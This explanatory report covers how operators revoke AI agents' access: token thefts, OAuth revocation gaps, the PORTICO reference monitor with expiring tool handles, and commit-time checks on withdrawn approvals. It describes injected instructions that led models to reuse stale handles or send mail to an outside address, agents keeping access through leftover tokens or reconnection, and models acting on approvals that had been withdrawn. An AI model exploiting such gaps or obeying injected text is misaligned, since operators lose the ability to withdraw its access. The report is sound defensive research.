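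*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an account by investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant. The thefts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application. The investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, whose servers accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

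The chat agent did not misbehave either, and nothing in the account suggests that the tokens kept working after 20 August. The main problem was that nobody revoked them for twelve days. If Salesforce had kept accepting a 60-minute access token until it expired, access would have lasted at most an hour longer.

Short-lived access tokens might not have ended the theft sooner, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. A thief can use a refresh token to keep getting new access tokens, although the authorization server may also require the application's own credentials. Hardt recommends tokens that work only for a sender who can prove knowledge of a secret, such as a private key, so that a thief who copied only the token could not use it. This does not help an operator withdraw an agent's own access, because an agent that has the key can still use the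 token.

The breach also shows that the number of calls can be a poor measure of the damage. Larsen and colleagues reproduce one of the attackers' queries, which requested up to 10,000 customer-support cases at once. If the 30 calls that could get through while a service relied on a stored reply were all such queries, they might return up to 300,000 cases.

Cancelling Drift's Salesforce tokens was not enough to contain the breach, because the attackers searched the exported data for other credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud service. The cancellation did not disable any of these, so the investigators told affected companies to find and replace each one.

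Drift also had tokens for services other than Salesforce, and revoking access at Salesforce did not revoke those tokens because each service had issued its own. On 28 August the investigators confirmed that the attackers had stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. The investigators then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

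### What Buildkite's emergency control leaves working

Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software, lets an organisation's administrators revoke OAuth access during a suspected security incident. Previously, they had to ask Buildkite's support team to do this. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, revoking access cancels both access and refresh tokens, including the administrator's own. It also covers remote MCP connections, so an AI agent that reaches Buildkite this way loses its access until a user authorizes it again.

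The same agent may have other ways in:

| What the agent uses to reach Buildkite | After an administrator revokes OAuth access |
|---|---|
| OAuth access token issued with a refresh token, including for remote MCP or the command-line tool | stops working until a user authorizes it again |
| OAuth access token issued without a refresh token | keeps working |
| Personal API access token, for example in an environment variable | keeps working |
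| Browser session in which a user has already logged in | keeps working |
| "Agent token", which is for the programs that run builds, not for AI agents | keeps working |

A coding agent might well have two of these, an MCP connection its user set up and a personal API token it found in the project's environment. After the revocation, its MCP calls would fail, but a script using the API token would still work. An administrator who tested only the MCP connection would conclude that the agent had lost its access.

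Buildkite revokes tokens in the background, so some may still work after the administrator confirms the revocation. The revocation does not affect later authorizations, so if a user sees the agent's connection fail and approves it again, the agent gets new tokens. To keep the agent out, the administrator also has to stop users from reconnecting it and separately find and cancel its other credentials.

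## Temporary tool handles that expire when a subtask ends

A token expires after a set time, whether or not the agent has finished its work. A 60-minute token outlasts a ten-minute repair by 50 minutes, and it can expire in the middle of a longer job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that token expiry solves only part of the problem, since a token may still be valid when the task is complete.

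Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority*, from June 2026, ties the end of access to the end of the work. Lingering authority is temporary access that an agent still has after the work that justified it has ended. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind about the agent. For example, an agent may request a file for a good reason and finish with it, but still have a working handle to it, which is now a stale handle.

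The paper presents PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents. Every access must go through the monitor, which can refuse it. PORTICO issues temporary tool handles and invalidates them when the subtask ends.

### A timeout repair, step by step

In the paper's running example, an agent has to pass an optional timeout setting through a Python project. Most of the work is in one file, but the agent also has to edit a second.

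1. The agent starts with handles for reading and writing src/api.py and its test file, and it can run those tests.
2. It tries to read notes/packaging.md, which has nothing to do with timeouts. PORTICO refuses. (The file is a lure that belongs to the experiment.)
3. It asks for access to src/serialization.py. The rules for this task allow that request, so PORTICO issues two handles, which appear at the agent's next turn. One, g0001:r1, allows reading and writing the file. The other, g0001:r2, allows reading its tests.
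4. The agent edits the file through g0001:r1.
5. PORTICO runs the serialization tests and they pass. Before it considers the agent's next request, it closes the grant.
6. Both handles are gone from the agent's next menu. If the agent presents g0001:r1 anyway, PORTICO refuses it as stale before anything touches the file.

The agent can still edit src/api.py after step 5, because that access never depended on the grant.

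### The contract and the handles

Before the task starts, somebody writes a *task contract*, which PORTICO compiles into four sets of rules. They cover the agent's initial access, the extra access it may request, the events that end each grant, and the things it may never do. In the timeout example, the agent may never read the packaging note, change the project's list of required packages or contact any network host.

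Requesting, granting and using extra access are separate steps. When the agent requests src/serialization.py, the request does not read the file. If a rule matches, PORTICO creates the handles, and the agent has to use them in a later call, which takes one extra turn. The model's stated reason can at most help PORTICO choose which rule to test.

Each handle belongs to a numbered grant period, which the paper calls an epoch. When the agent presents a handle, PORTICO looks it up in its own records and checks the task, epoch, resource, privilege and effect. The agent cannot write to a file with a handle for reading it, or use any handle from a closed epoch. Santos-Grueiro calls this access a capability, but a PORTICO handle carries no right by itself, and in that respect resembles a caretaker's forwarder.

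The tools that read and write files accept handles, not paths, although some compatibility wrappers accept a path only if it matches a live handle. An agent can therefore use a remembered path only to make a new request.

The paper states the rule formally. Let s be the current state of the task, L the set of live grants, and α an operation on a particular resource, such as writing to src/serialization.py. The set V of operations that the agent can carry out is

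V = { α ∈ Init(s) ∪ Granted(L, s) : J(α, s) }

In words, an operation is in the set if it comes from the agent's initial access or from a live grant, and if it also passes J, the monitor's test that the operation is justified in the current state. PORTICO permits a call a, which would perform the operation α(a), only if

α(a) ∈ V, no global rule denies α(a), and the handle presented is initial or live.

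At step 5, the grant leaves L. Writing to src/serialization.py was in V only because of that grant, so it leaves V too. An operation that another live grant also covered would stay in V. PORTICO recomputes V before each request, so it checks permissions at every use.

Closing a grant disables the handles the agent holds but does not always stop the agent from obtaining new ones. If the rule for src/serialization.py still matches when the agent asks again, PORTICO can issue a second grant with new handles, though g0001:r1 stays disabled. Santos-Grueiro recommends that a closed grant reopen only after a fresh event that the monitor trusts, such as a new workflow phase or a person's approval.

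### Who decides that the subtask is over

PORTICO treats a subtask as finished when tests pass, provided the monitor itself launched them, or when the orchestrator, the program that manages the agent's workflow, marks a subgoal as complete or moves to the next phase. A subtask also ends when the run ends or when a person revokes the grant through an authenticated interface.

PORTICO logs a model's statement that it has finished as untrusted text, which can neither close nor extend a grant. A model that ends its own access early does little harm, but if closing a grant depended on that statement, an agent that had followed malicious instructions in a web page could keep its access by never saying it had finished.

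The agent still influences some of the trusted events. The serialization grant closes when the tests pass, which depends on the code the agent writes. An agent that left the code broken could keep the grant until the workflow changed phase or the run ended. The contract reduces this risk by listing more than one closing event. It also gives the agent read-only access to the serialization tests, so the agent cannot rewrite them to make the grant close earlier or later.

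### The same grants with and without revocation

To measure what revocation adds, Santos-Grueiro built a comparator that differs from PORTICO only in that it never revokes the grants it issues. Both start with the same access and issue the same grants at the same turns. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model.

In ten runs, the agent used a temporary grant, the grant's work ended, and the agent then tried to use the access again. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparator allowed all ten. Further tests tried actions with lasting effects:

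| Late request | Made by | Executed under PORTICO | Executed without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file again | Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Write to a file | a fixed script, with no model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Change a file or git data, or contact a network host | a script imitating a misled agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Change a file or git data, or contact a network host | Qwen3-Coder, after an injected instruction to reuse the handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

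In the last two tests, two cases involved file changes, two involved git changes, and two involved network contact with stand-in hosts. In every case, the agent could use its handle normally while the grant was live.

The split is so clean partly because a monitor that deletes a handle refuses it afterwards, while one that keeps the handle still accepts it. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the software follows its own protocol, and the later tests as targeted follow-ups that do not estimate how often an attack would succeed. The samples are also smaller than they look, since repeated runs of one episode at the model's most deterministic setting are not independent.

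The ten-run test does show that the usual measures, task success and rule violations, fail to detect leftover access. In all ten runs, both systems completed the task, stayed within scope and executed nothing that the contract forbade, but one of them left the agent with access it no longer needed.

### Hiding a tool and disabling its handle

When a grant closes, PORTICO removes its handles from the model's menu and refuses them if the model presents them anyway. Many agent systems only remove the handles, which is weaker because the model may still use a handle it saw earlier.

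MCP shows the difference clearly because it uses separate requests for listing tools and calling them. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2025), a server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, and the client then fetches the list again. Under the current rules, the notice goes only to clients that have subscribed to it, and clients may store the list for as long as the server specifies (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client may therefore keep showing the model a tool that the server has removed.

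This does no harm if the server also refuses the call. The specification separately requires servers to implement proper access controls, but some haven't. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an MCP server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines. Administrators could set the server to offer only read-only tools, only non-destructive tools or only tools on a chosen list. Before version 3.6.0, the server applied these settings when a client asked which tools were available, but not when a client called a tool. Anyone who knew the name of a hidden tool could still run it, which made the control "effectively cosmetic", according to the entry. An agent that had seen the full list of tools before an administrator tightened the setting would have had the names in its context.

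According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP server's tool list may depend on the authorization sent with a request, but it must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A server therefore can't end access by dropping a tool from an agent's list just because that agent's last call finished a subtask. Instead, the harness could use a token with fewer permissions for the next request, or the list could stay the same while the tools take temporary handles as arguments, which the server can then refuse. The file and test tools in the MCP server that Santos-Grueiro supplies with PORTICO take such handles.

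The protocol's guidance for tools that keep state, such as an open browser or a shopping cart, similarly has the server return a handle that the model passes back in later calls. For a server that authenticates its callers, the guidance describes the handle as "a name, not a capability" and advises checking the caller's authorization at every call. Without authentication, the handle is a bearer token, so it should be hard to guess and have a limited lifetime. This is advice, not a requirement. The guidance also suggests that a call with an expired handle return an error indicating that it has expired, so the model can create a new one. If access has been revoked, the tool that creates handles must also refuse to issue a new one.

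Disabling a handle without hiding anything from the model works about as well for security as doing both. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that had the same rules for grants, handles and closure, but whose broad menu kept showing the model resources it could not currently use. Neither version executed a forbidden action across four episodes, each run five times. Blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84 with the broad menu.

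That increase is weak evidence that hiding handles helps the model plan. Only 5 of the 20 runs succeeded under either version, and the entire difference came from the failed runs. In a separate check on eight other episodes, the result reversed, with 48 blocked proposals under PORTICO and 39 under the broad menu. A low count of blocked proposals also doesn't mean that a system is safe. The comparator without revocation blocked only 60 proposals in the original 20 runs, and a cruder filter blocked 25 but let 10 forbidden actions through.

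### What closing a grant costs

Temporary grants let an agent start with little access and still finish its work. Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements on three sets of small, purpose-built repositories, running each scenario five times:

| Test set | Measure | Full access | Fixed allowlist | PORTICO, initial access only | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 scenarios with forbidden files in reach | runs with a violation | 100% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
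| 37 bounded coding tasks | tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| 14 tasks with hostile or misleading context | runs with a violation | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The zero violation counts are limited evidence because the same contract defines what PORTICO refuses and what the scorer counts as a violation. They show that PORTICO enforced the contract, not that it determined independently what the agent should be allowed to do. The completion figures are more informative. The agent finished about a fifth of the coding tasks when it couldn't request more access. Allowing requests raised completion to 161 of 185 runs, still fewer than the 180 under the fixed allowlist.

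The agent also worked on pinned copies of eight public Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In one run, it edited Flask's session code, received read-only access to src/flask/app.py, and was refused access to the project's packaging file. All six arrangements completed all 14 tasks without a violation, so this part of the study shows that PORTICO can work with real project layouts but cannot show that it improved safety.

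In further runs on real repositories, using several models and setups, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and setup, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. In some failures, a grant closed before the agent had finished with it. In others, the contract offered no trusted way to reopen a grant, or the agent did not ask for a new one. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, unlike a stale handle. Operators may still be tempted to turn revocation off if about a quarter of their tasks fail.

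A small test with three leading models of the time used three episodes per model:

| Model | Completed under PORTICO | Completed without revocation | Completed with full access | Out of scope with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All three models stayed in scope both under PORTICO and without revocation. These runs suggest that stronger models can work with the request procedure, although Gemini did worse with it. They provide no evidence about the effect of revocation, because the scores are the same whether or not the grants closed.

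### Wrong contracts, unwatched routes and calls in flight

PORTICO cannot detect a mistake in its contract. When Santos-Grueiro altered the timeout contract, removing the rule for src/serialization.py blocked the repair. Making the file available from the start left no temporary grant to close, so the agent had access for the whole task. Adding a rule that allowed the packaging note let the agent read it. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. Eight templates covered the 70 episodes in the author's own collection, but this provides little evidence about an unfamiliar codebase.

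Every call also has to go through the monitor. Shell commands are hard to check because one line can read files, install packages and contact a server. PORTICO tries to identify these effects before running a command, and a command it cannot classify either needs explicit approval or fails. But it only controls what the agent may start, so closing a grant leaves a running command's open file descriptors working. Most of the operating-system restrictions have the same limitation.

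Some calls may be under way when a grant closes. This happens when a harness runs calls in parallel or sends work to a remote service, and PORTICO's experiments do not cover it because they run calls one at a time. Suppose the agent queues a write to a remote copy of the file at 10:04, the tests pass and the grant closes at 10:05, and the queue delivers the write at 10:06. PORTICO approved the write while the grant was live, and the remote service has no record that the grant has since closed.

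Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this situation with simulated services in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In two runs the controller only cancelled the task, and in one it only retired the grant period, so that nobody could obtain new access under it. In all three, the effect scheduled earlier still went through. It was blocked when the controller also placed a *fence*, a check where the service accepts effects that refuses anything from a retired period. The fence worked in two ordinary runs, after a restart, and against an old process still sending requests. These are single demonstrations, but they match how the protocols work. MCP treats cancelling a task as a request to the service, and an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped.

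With a fence, the remote service would compare the 10:06 write's grant period number with that of the latest period it knows to be open. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) likewise moves the check to the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still withhold an action's lasting effect.

### Independent work on expiring tool permissions

No other group appears to have replicated the PORTICO result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents that appeared the same month, found that researchers had largely neglected how revocation works in practice, especially when agents have delegated access. The closest independent study is *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examines a different system and reaches a similar result.

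Yu and colleagues count unnecessary access step by step. If Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step t and Pₜ is the set it needs at that step, the total exposure over a task is

Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

which adds one for each permission that the agent has but does not need at each step. Consider a task with three steps in which an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message:

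| Step | All permissions from the start | Each permission added when needed | Each permission for one step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | read, change, send | read | read |
| Change | read, change, send | read, change | change |
| Send | read, change, send | read, change, send | send |
| Total exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Adding permissions only when the agent needs them halves the exposure, but only by reducing exposure before the agent uses each permission. Three units in each of the first two columns are stale, meaning the agent has already used the permission and will not need it again.

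The same pattern held when Yu and colleagues replayed 12 fixed workflows involving storage, communication and cloud services. Average exposure was 117.33 for an agent with every permission in its domain, 26 for one that received the whole task's permissions at the start, and 13 for one that received them as needed. The stale part was 13 in all three cases. Only expiry reduced it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it fell to zero "by construction", because the experiment removed each permission as soon as its step ended.

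Temporary tool handles address a problem that careful scoping alone does not solve. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), for example, proposes computing an agent's permissions from the text of its task when someone assigns it. That can remove permissions the task never needs, but without expiry the agent keeps each remaining permission after last using it.

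Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mailbox. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the approved reply, a delivery receipt arrived with an injected instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send this second message in all 12 runs that contained the instruction. The message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The agent finished its own task every time.

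Like the PORTICO tests, this one is narrow, with one workflow, one injected instruction and three random seeds that produced identical behaviour. The expiring version was set up in advance with the permission each step needed. A real harness would have to infer these permissions or be given them, as PORTICO is by its contract. The timing of the attack also mattered, because the simulator generally checks the kind of action and not its details. Expiry alone would not have stopped the agent from writing to the wrong address during the send step.

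Other designs end access after a set number of uses. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a language model proposes short-term permissions called leases, and a fixed program outside the model decides whether to accept them. Each lease covers a particular operation, object and set of arguments, and expires once used, so a lease to file an issue in a bug tracker ends after the first issue. The system also turns accepted leases into operating-system rules on files, programs and network access, so it can cover some of what a shell command does after it starts. CapLease, the system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), keeps a durable record of how often an agent has used an authorization. Because the record does not depend on any one token, the agent cannot repeat an approved action by presenting a fresh token.

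Single-use permissions work well for actions such as sending a payment, where one approval should lead to one effect. They work less well for repairs, where an agent may edit and test the same file twenty times. Frequent expiry can also defeat its purpose if a person has to approve each renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that users tire of too many requests and choose a broad option that remembers their approval, which gives the agent lasting access again.

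## Approvals withdrawn between the decision and the action

Even when an approval covers only a single action, that action can go ahead after the person who gave the approval has withdrawn it. Suppose a release manager approves a deployment at 10:00. The agent reads the approval and prepares the request. At 10:05 the manager learns of a problem and withdraws the approval, and at 10:10 the agent sends the request. The deployment service checks that the program and the target are the ones the manager approved. Withdrawing the approval changed neither the program nor the target, so both checks pass, and the service deploys the program and reports success.

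Santos-Grueiro describes a case like this in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a July 2026 preprint that has since been revised. PORTICO would not close this gap, because it cannot control a request once a remote service has received it. The service also can't rely on the agent to stop, since most models in the paper's trials went ahead when they weren't told of the change.

### Seventeen fixed flaws in agent products

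Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories. Thirteen concern the personal agent OpenClaw, and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code have two each. To be included, an advisory had to name a version that fixed the flaw, an approval or operator policy, and a lasting effect that went beyond that approval or policy.

In five cases, the product relied on an approval even though something had changed since it was given. For instance, someone could rewrite an approved script before it ran, or an operator could tighten the policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

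In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval never covered what the product did. Some approval prompts left out part of the command. Other approvals were for one machine or folder, but the product acted on another. In one case, choosing "Allow Always" for an exact command also allowed the same program to run with different arguments.

Only the queued action resembles a revocation. In the other cases nobody had withdrawn anything, so a check that the approval was still in force would have passed. Most of the fixes check one more fact when the action runs, such as the script's contents or the machine's name. For the queued action, the product now checks the policy when it delivers the action to the machine that will run it, but there is still a short interval between that check and the run.

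A flaw in Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, is closer to the deployment example. Until a fix in 2024, a user could rebuild an earlier run even if an administrator had since revoked approval for its script. Santos-Grueiro ran the vendor's test and confirmed that the version before the fix allowed the rebuild and the fixed version blocked it.

The collection doesn't show how common such flaws are, because about three quarters of those in it come from one product and Santos-Grueiro set the rules for including them. A language model applied the same rules to 21 candidates, and its decisions matched the original ones for 18.

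### What agent products recheck before an approved call runs

Santos-Grueiro also examined how five products treat a tool call that a person has approved:

| Product | What happens when an approved call runs |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4, a library for building agents | It matches answers to waiting calls by their position in a list. It does not reread the approval policy or outside facts. |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0, a toolkit for coding agents | It runs every waiting action once the user confirms. It does not reread the approval policy or outside facts. |
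| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | It looks up a stored decision for that call's identifier and arguments. |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | When it opens a file, it checks again where the path leads. |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The documentation does not state what a one-time approval is tied to. |

When these products recheck anything, each check covers only one kind of change on one route. None of the checks in the table would notify the deployment service that the release manager had withdrawn approval at 10:05.

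LangChain has since added a mode that pauses each call separately and gives it its own identifier, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*. The mode makes it harder to attach an answer to the wrong call, but an approved call still runs as the model proposed it.

A rule change can even override a refusal in LangChain. Developers can supply a function that decides which calls need review, and LangChain runs it again when the agent resumes. If the function no longer requires review, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the function requires review only outside office hours, which start at 09:00. A call pauses at 08:55, the reviewer rejects it at 09:05, and it runs anyway. The documentation warns that the function must give the same result for the same call.

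In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an "always allow" approval apparently still applies after someone tightens the rules, until the run ends. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, as it stood in April 2026, explains that a developer can store a lasting approval for a tool, which survives saving and reloading the run. Before each call, the software checks whether the tool needs approval, and if it finds a stored decision, it proceeds without asking. An approval given under the old rule would therefore also satisfy a stricter one.

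When a developer resumes a run with new settings, the software merges saved approvals into them by default, according to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. The developer may not expect the old approvals to come back. A "replace" option uses the new settings as they are.

When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule allowing it, which also applies to future sessions in the same repository. Claude Code checks rules that deny a call first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it, so a new deny rule overrides a saved approval for any call that both match. Anthropic states that adding or removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a turn. Before version 2.1.234, the user's command to change the rules had to wait until the turn finished.

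Approvals for editing files, by contrast, last until the session ends. Claude Code does not save them to the settings file, so users who look there for approvals to withdraw won't find these.

A new deny rule matches the text of a shell command, so it may also miss a program it was meant to block if the agent starts that program another way. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that file rules do not cover a script that opens files itself, and recommends an operating-system sandbox for that case.

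### Five conditions for one change

Checking one more fact after each advisory fixes known flaws one at a time. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called *commit-time authorization*. When a service reaches the commit point for a change, one complete justification must cover exactly that change. For an agent that wants to close ticket 42 in a ticket system, a justification can have five parts:

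1. **Grant.** A live approval names this change.
2. **Premises.** The facts on which the approval rests still hold. For example, the ticket is still at version 7, the version for which the approver gave the approval.
3. **Dependencies.** Any steps that had to come first are complete, such as a second reviewer's decision.
4. **Exact-effect binding.** The request that the service is about to carry out has the same target, operation and content as the one that was approved. An approval for ticket 42 fails here if the request is for ticket 99.
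5. **Eligible path.** Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run, or the branch of the workflow, that sent the request.

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but a policy can leave out the other parts if they don't matter for a particular kind of change.

Different services usually hold these facts. An approval service records whether the grant is live, the ticket service records the version, and the program that manages the agents tracks which runs are still active. Each signs a claim about its own fact and adds the identifier of the justification that the claim belongs to. The agent can pass these identifiers along but cannot create or alter a claim.

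An agent may have several possible justifications, for instance because two people approved the same change. The rule requires that

∃ J such that ∀ required parts p, part p of J is valid now.

At least one justification must pass every part of the check. The change can still go ahead if only one of the two approvers withdraws.

### A live approval combined with the wrong version number

A program that checks each fact separately tests something weaker:

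∀ required parts p, ∃ J such that part p of J is valid now.

Here the valid parts may come from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro gives an example, to which the times below are added:

- At 10:00, ticket 42 is at version 7. An approver gives approval 3 for closing it.
- At 10:04, a colleague edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
- At 10:05, the approver gives approval 4 for closing the ticket at version 8.
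- At 10:08, the approver withdraws approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in place.
- At 10:10, the agent tries to close the ticket.

| What the agent presents | Is the approval live? | Is the version current? | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own version claim | yes | no, it names version 7 | no |
| Approval 4 with its own version claim | no | yes | no |
| Approval 3 with approval 4's version claim | yes | yes | no, because the claims carry different identifiers |

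A program that checked only for a live approval and a current version number would accept the third combination, because both are genuine and up to date. But no live approval covers closing the ticket at version 8. The 10:04 edit might have added a reason to keep the ticket open, which the approver could not have considered when giving approval 3.

The identifiers prevent this mistake. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check from the test software, the service applied the mixed combination. With the check restored, the software refused it.

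In many systems, a simpler solution is for the approval itself to name the ticket version. Santos-Grueiro allows this and uses it in the timing tests. Separate claims are useful when the approval service cannot confirm every fact that matters. The mistake may also be rare in practice, since Santos-Grueiro found it only in constructed cases and in none of the 17 advisories.

### Checking and writing in one step

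COMMITGATE, the software that Santos-Grueiro built for this rule, runs before the service that applies the change. It verifies the signatures, looks up the current facts and picks the first complete justification. A positive result is only provisional, because the approver can still withdraw approval before the service writes the change. This is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Checking closer to the write shortens the interval between the two but can't remove it.

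To remove the gap between checking an approval and acting on it, the service must check and write in one indivisible step, such as a database transaction that locks the approval and the ticket. If the approval is withdrawn before this step, the service refuses the write. If it is withdrawn later, the change still had authority when the service made it. A withdrawal that arrives during the step waits for the lock, so it takes effect afterward.

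Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services that managed a web page, a ticket and a workflow branch. The test put each arrangement through 24 cases, and the service was supposed to apply the change in only half of them.

| Arrangement | Authorized changes applied | Unauthorized changes applied |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Separate recheck of the resource before the write | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
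| Full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The nine failures in the second row include every case in which authority ended after the first check. The methods in the last two rows are equally safe, so the protection comes from the check inside the write, not from CommitGate. CommitGate adds shared code for services with different rules, earlier refusals, and a report of which evidence is missing.

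CommitGate's check also worked with LangChain's approval feature. In 23 runs, someone changed the ticket or the approval conditions while a call was waiting for approval. LangChain on its own applied all 28 writes the agents requested, although none was authorized. In matched runs with the check added, it blocked all 28. LangChain runs an approved call without giving the model another turn, so the models had no chance to detect the change.

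*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar check that uses a version number. Each authorization for an action includes the version number of the approvals it depends on. The system can be configured to increase this number when an approval is withdrawn, and the component that enforces the decision must then reject any authorization with the old number. The agent's general permissions don't change.

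A strict check can also refuse changes that the approver wanted. In one of Santos-Grueiro's cases, a person approved two writes to a ticket at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain applied both writes when run without the added protection, but the protected version refused the second every time. The refusal follows the declared policy, but someone who approves two edits together probably wants both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that several tool calls may carry out one decision by the user, and that a new call doesn't need a new approval if it stays within that decision's limits.

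A policy that defines an approval's premises too broadly can block actions that are still authorized. Santos-Grueiro tested nine harmless changes, such as withdrawing the approval for a different action. The protected services completed all nine authorized actions when each approval depended only on facts about its own action, but none when each depended on a counter for the whole service. Both versions refused all six actions that were no longer authorized.

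### When another service holds the approval

A single transaction works if one service stores both the approval and the ticket. But companies often use separate services for the two, and the ticket service can't lock a record in the approval service's database. It could check that the approval is still valid before updating the ticket, but the approval might be withdrawn between the check and the update.

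Santos-Grueiro handles this with a *reservation*, a short-lived permit for one change:

1. CommitGate finds a complete justification and sends it to the approval service.
2. The approval service checks the justification again and issues a reservation. This names the approval, the policy version, the exact change, the ticket version and an expiry time, and includes a number that works only once.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation in the same transaction as the write. It refuses if the reservation has expired, if the ticket has moved to another version, or if it has seen the number before.
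4. If the write succeeds, the ticket service records the number as used.

The reservation puts the decision where the ticket service can check it, but it also weakens revocation. If the approver withdraws approval after step 2, the ticket service isn't notified and will accept the reservation until it expires. Changes to dependencies or the eligible path after step 2 are also missed, because nobody checks them again. A reservation resembles a signed access token or a lease in this respect.

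The delay has a limit. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the largest error in either service's clock. The ticket service can use the reservation for at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks within 1 second of the true time, this gives 30 + 2 × 1 = 32 seconds. The worst case occurs when the approval service's clock is a second fast as it sets the expiry time and the ticket service's clock is a second slow as it reads it.

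A reservation's lifetime can be much shorter than 30 seconds, because CommitGate requests the reservation only after the agent has submitted its action. In a test with 16 simultaneous clients, each changing a different record, more than 95% of changes finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.69% within 300 milliseconds. The services in this test ran in a single data-centre zone, and each client had its own process. When all 16 clients shared one process on a desktop computer, almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds.

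Longer lifetimes don't help when agents compete for the same record. If 16 agents hold reservations for version 7 of one ticket, the first write creates version 8 and the other 15 fail. In the tests, one in 16 succeeded, even with a lifetime of 10 seconds.

Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with other checks in a workflow where an approval service and a ticket service were separate. The ticket itself never changed:

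| Check | Approval withdrawn before the first check | Approval withdrawn after the first check |
|---|---|---|
| None | applied | applied |
| Ticket version only, checked in the write | applied | applied |
| Client reads both services again, then writes | refused | applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | refused | refused |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs. The repetition adds little evidence, because the models had prepared the request before the approval changed, and after that the outcome depended only on the check. When a second live approval covered the requested change, all four arrangements applied it.

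In the last cell of the table, the approver withdrew after CommitGate's check but before the approval service issued the reservation, so the service did not issue one. Only a scripted test with a simulated clock covered withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime. In that test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the approver withdrew at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 but refused it at tick 13.

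An operator who needs immediate revocation therefore needs a different design, and Santos-Grueiro suggests revocable reservations or a commit that both services coordinate. CONTINUITY, a rival system from 2026, checks for revocation again when the action takes effect, so withdrawing approval during a permit's lifetime stops the action. But when Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had moved on to version 8.

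### What the proofs and timings cover

Santos-Grueiro checked a mathematical model of the design with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Within the model:

- Every change the service applies has one complete justification that is valid at that moment.
- Each reservation works only once, only for the exact change it names, and only within the time limit.
- If the policy requires a premise, any justification the service accepts includes a live approval given for the resource's current version.

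These results assume that every protected change goes through the service and that the check and the write happen as one step. The time limit also requires clocks to stay within the stated error. The third guarantee also requires that the services make honest claims and never reuse an identifier for a different justification, and that a resource never returns to an old version number.

The proofs cover the model, not the Python programs used in the tests, and they leave out recovery after a crash. The two prototypes with separate services don't meet all the conditions for the third guarantee. In one, for example, the version claim comes from what the agent saw rather than from the approval's record. What the agent saw happened to match the record in the experiments, but a real system would have to ensure that they match.

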